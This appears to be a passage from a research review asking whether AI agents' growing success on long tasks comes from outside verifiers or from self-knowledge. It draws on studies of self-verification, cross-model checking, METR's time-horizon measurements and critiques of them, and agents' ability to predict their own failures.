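Planning problems allow a direct comparison between outside checks and self-criticism. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports that Stechly and others, whose results counted against self-criticism, found that a sound outside verifier did improve models' plans. A plan validator can simulate each action and identify the first one that breaks a rule, which gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the plan.

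Another language model is a less dependable checker. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models judge individual steps in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly approved 92.9% of the valid steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in other models'. Gemini may be biased towards its own work, or its errors may simply be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, struggled to find errors in the stronger models' work, so adding a second model helps only if it is good enough at checking.

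Outside checks are not always available. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) notes that tools can verify work reliably in some fields, but only on tasks for which a suitable tool exists. For other tasks, self-verification may be the only check available, and its value varies. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), having the same model check its answers was a good guide to which ones to trust on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. It was an unstable guide on another kind of question, possibly because a model can detect weak reasoning more easily than a fluently worded falsehood.

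Some evidence also suggests that learning to check answers helps a model produce better ones. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) alternated ordinary training with training in self-verification. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 22.7%, and accuracy also rose in most of the other comparisons. This supports the self-knowledge view better than the calibration rewards in the previous section, which left accuracy about the same. But the gain is small, and the model was learning to judge finished answers, not to predict whether it would succeed.

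### Longer tasks, with and without checks

Agents have been getting much better at long tasks in any case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

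*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon measure, put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's chart as four months, or eightfold growth a year. It also reports that METR's November 2026 update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

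The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The lengths may also not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its own internal work.

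A long task in METR's sense differs greatly from a long Hanoi puzzle. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The Hanoi puzzle requires the model to know only the last move and the current position, so MAKER's million moves don't show that voting could extend an agent's time horizon.

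METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest a limit to repeated attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Voting or retrying can help only with the mixed group. The tasks it always fails require a different approach or someone else to take over, and accurately predicting those failures would prevent wasted attempts.

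### Did self-assessment improve too?

If self-knowledge were driving the growth in time horizons, it should have improved over the same period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Some of this adaptation may be self-monitoring, but coding agents often learn of a mistake from an error message or a failed test, and can respond well without having doubted their work beforehand.

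Direct measurements of self-assessment show much less progress. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of capability gains brought only small improvements in overall reliability, which includes how well agents predict their own failures. On GAIA, agents did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. The newer models Variengien tested still estimated their own abilities badly.

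Comparisons between models of different sizes give a similar result. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions. Larger models were more accurate, but their confidence was no better at tracking whether they were right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* found that self-verification improved with size within one family of models, but size alone could not explain the differences across all the models tested.

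Progress has been clearest where outside checks are available. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify answers and developers can use the results as rewards in training. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. Within a year, the best evaluation designs moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it.

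This pattern fits the view that reliability comes from outside the model, at least during training, but it doesn't show that self-knowledge is useless. Time horizons could grow quickly without self-knowledge but faster with it, and it might help most on the tasks that are hardest to check, which METR's time-horizon measurements mostly leave out.

A rise in both measures would be just as hard to interpret. Larger models and more training could improve task performance and self-assessment separately, and an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated simply by succeeding more often. To test whether self-assessment causes agents to finish longer tasks, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the model, the harness and the amount of computation the same. They could give some agents accurate forecasts of their own success and others the same forecasts shuffled between tasks, then compare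 how much work each group completed.
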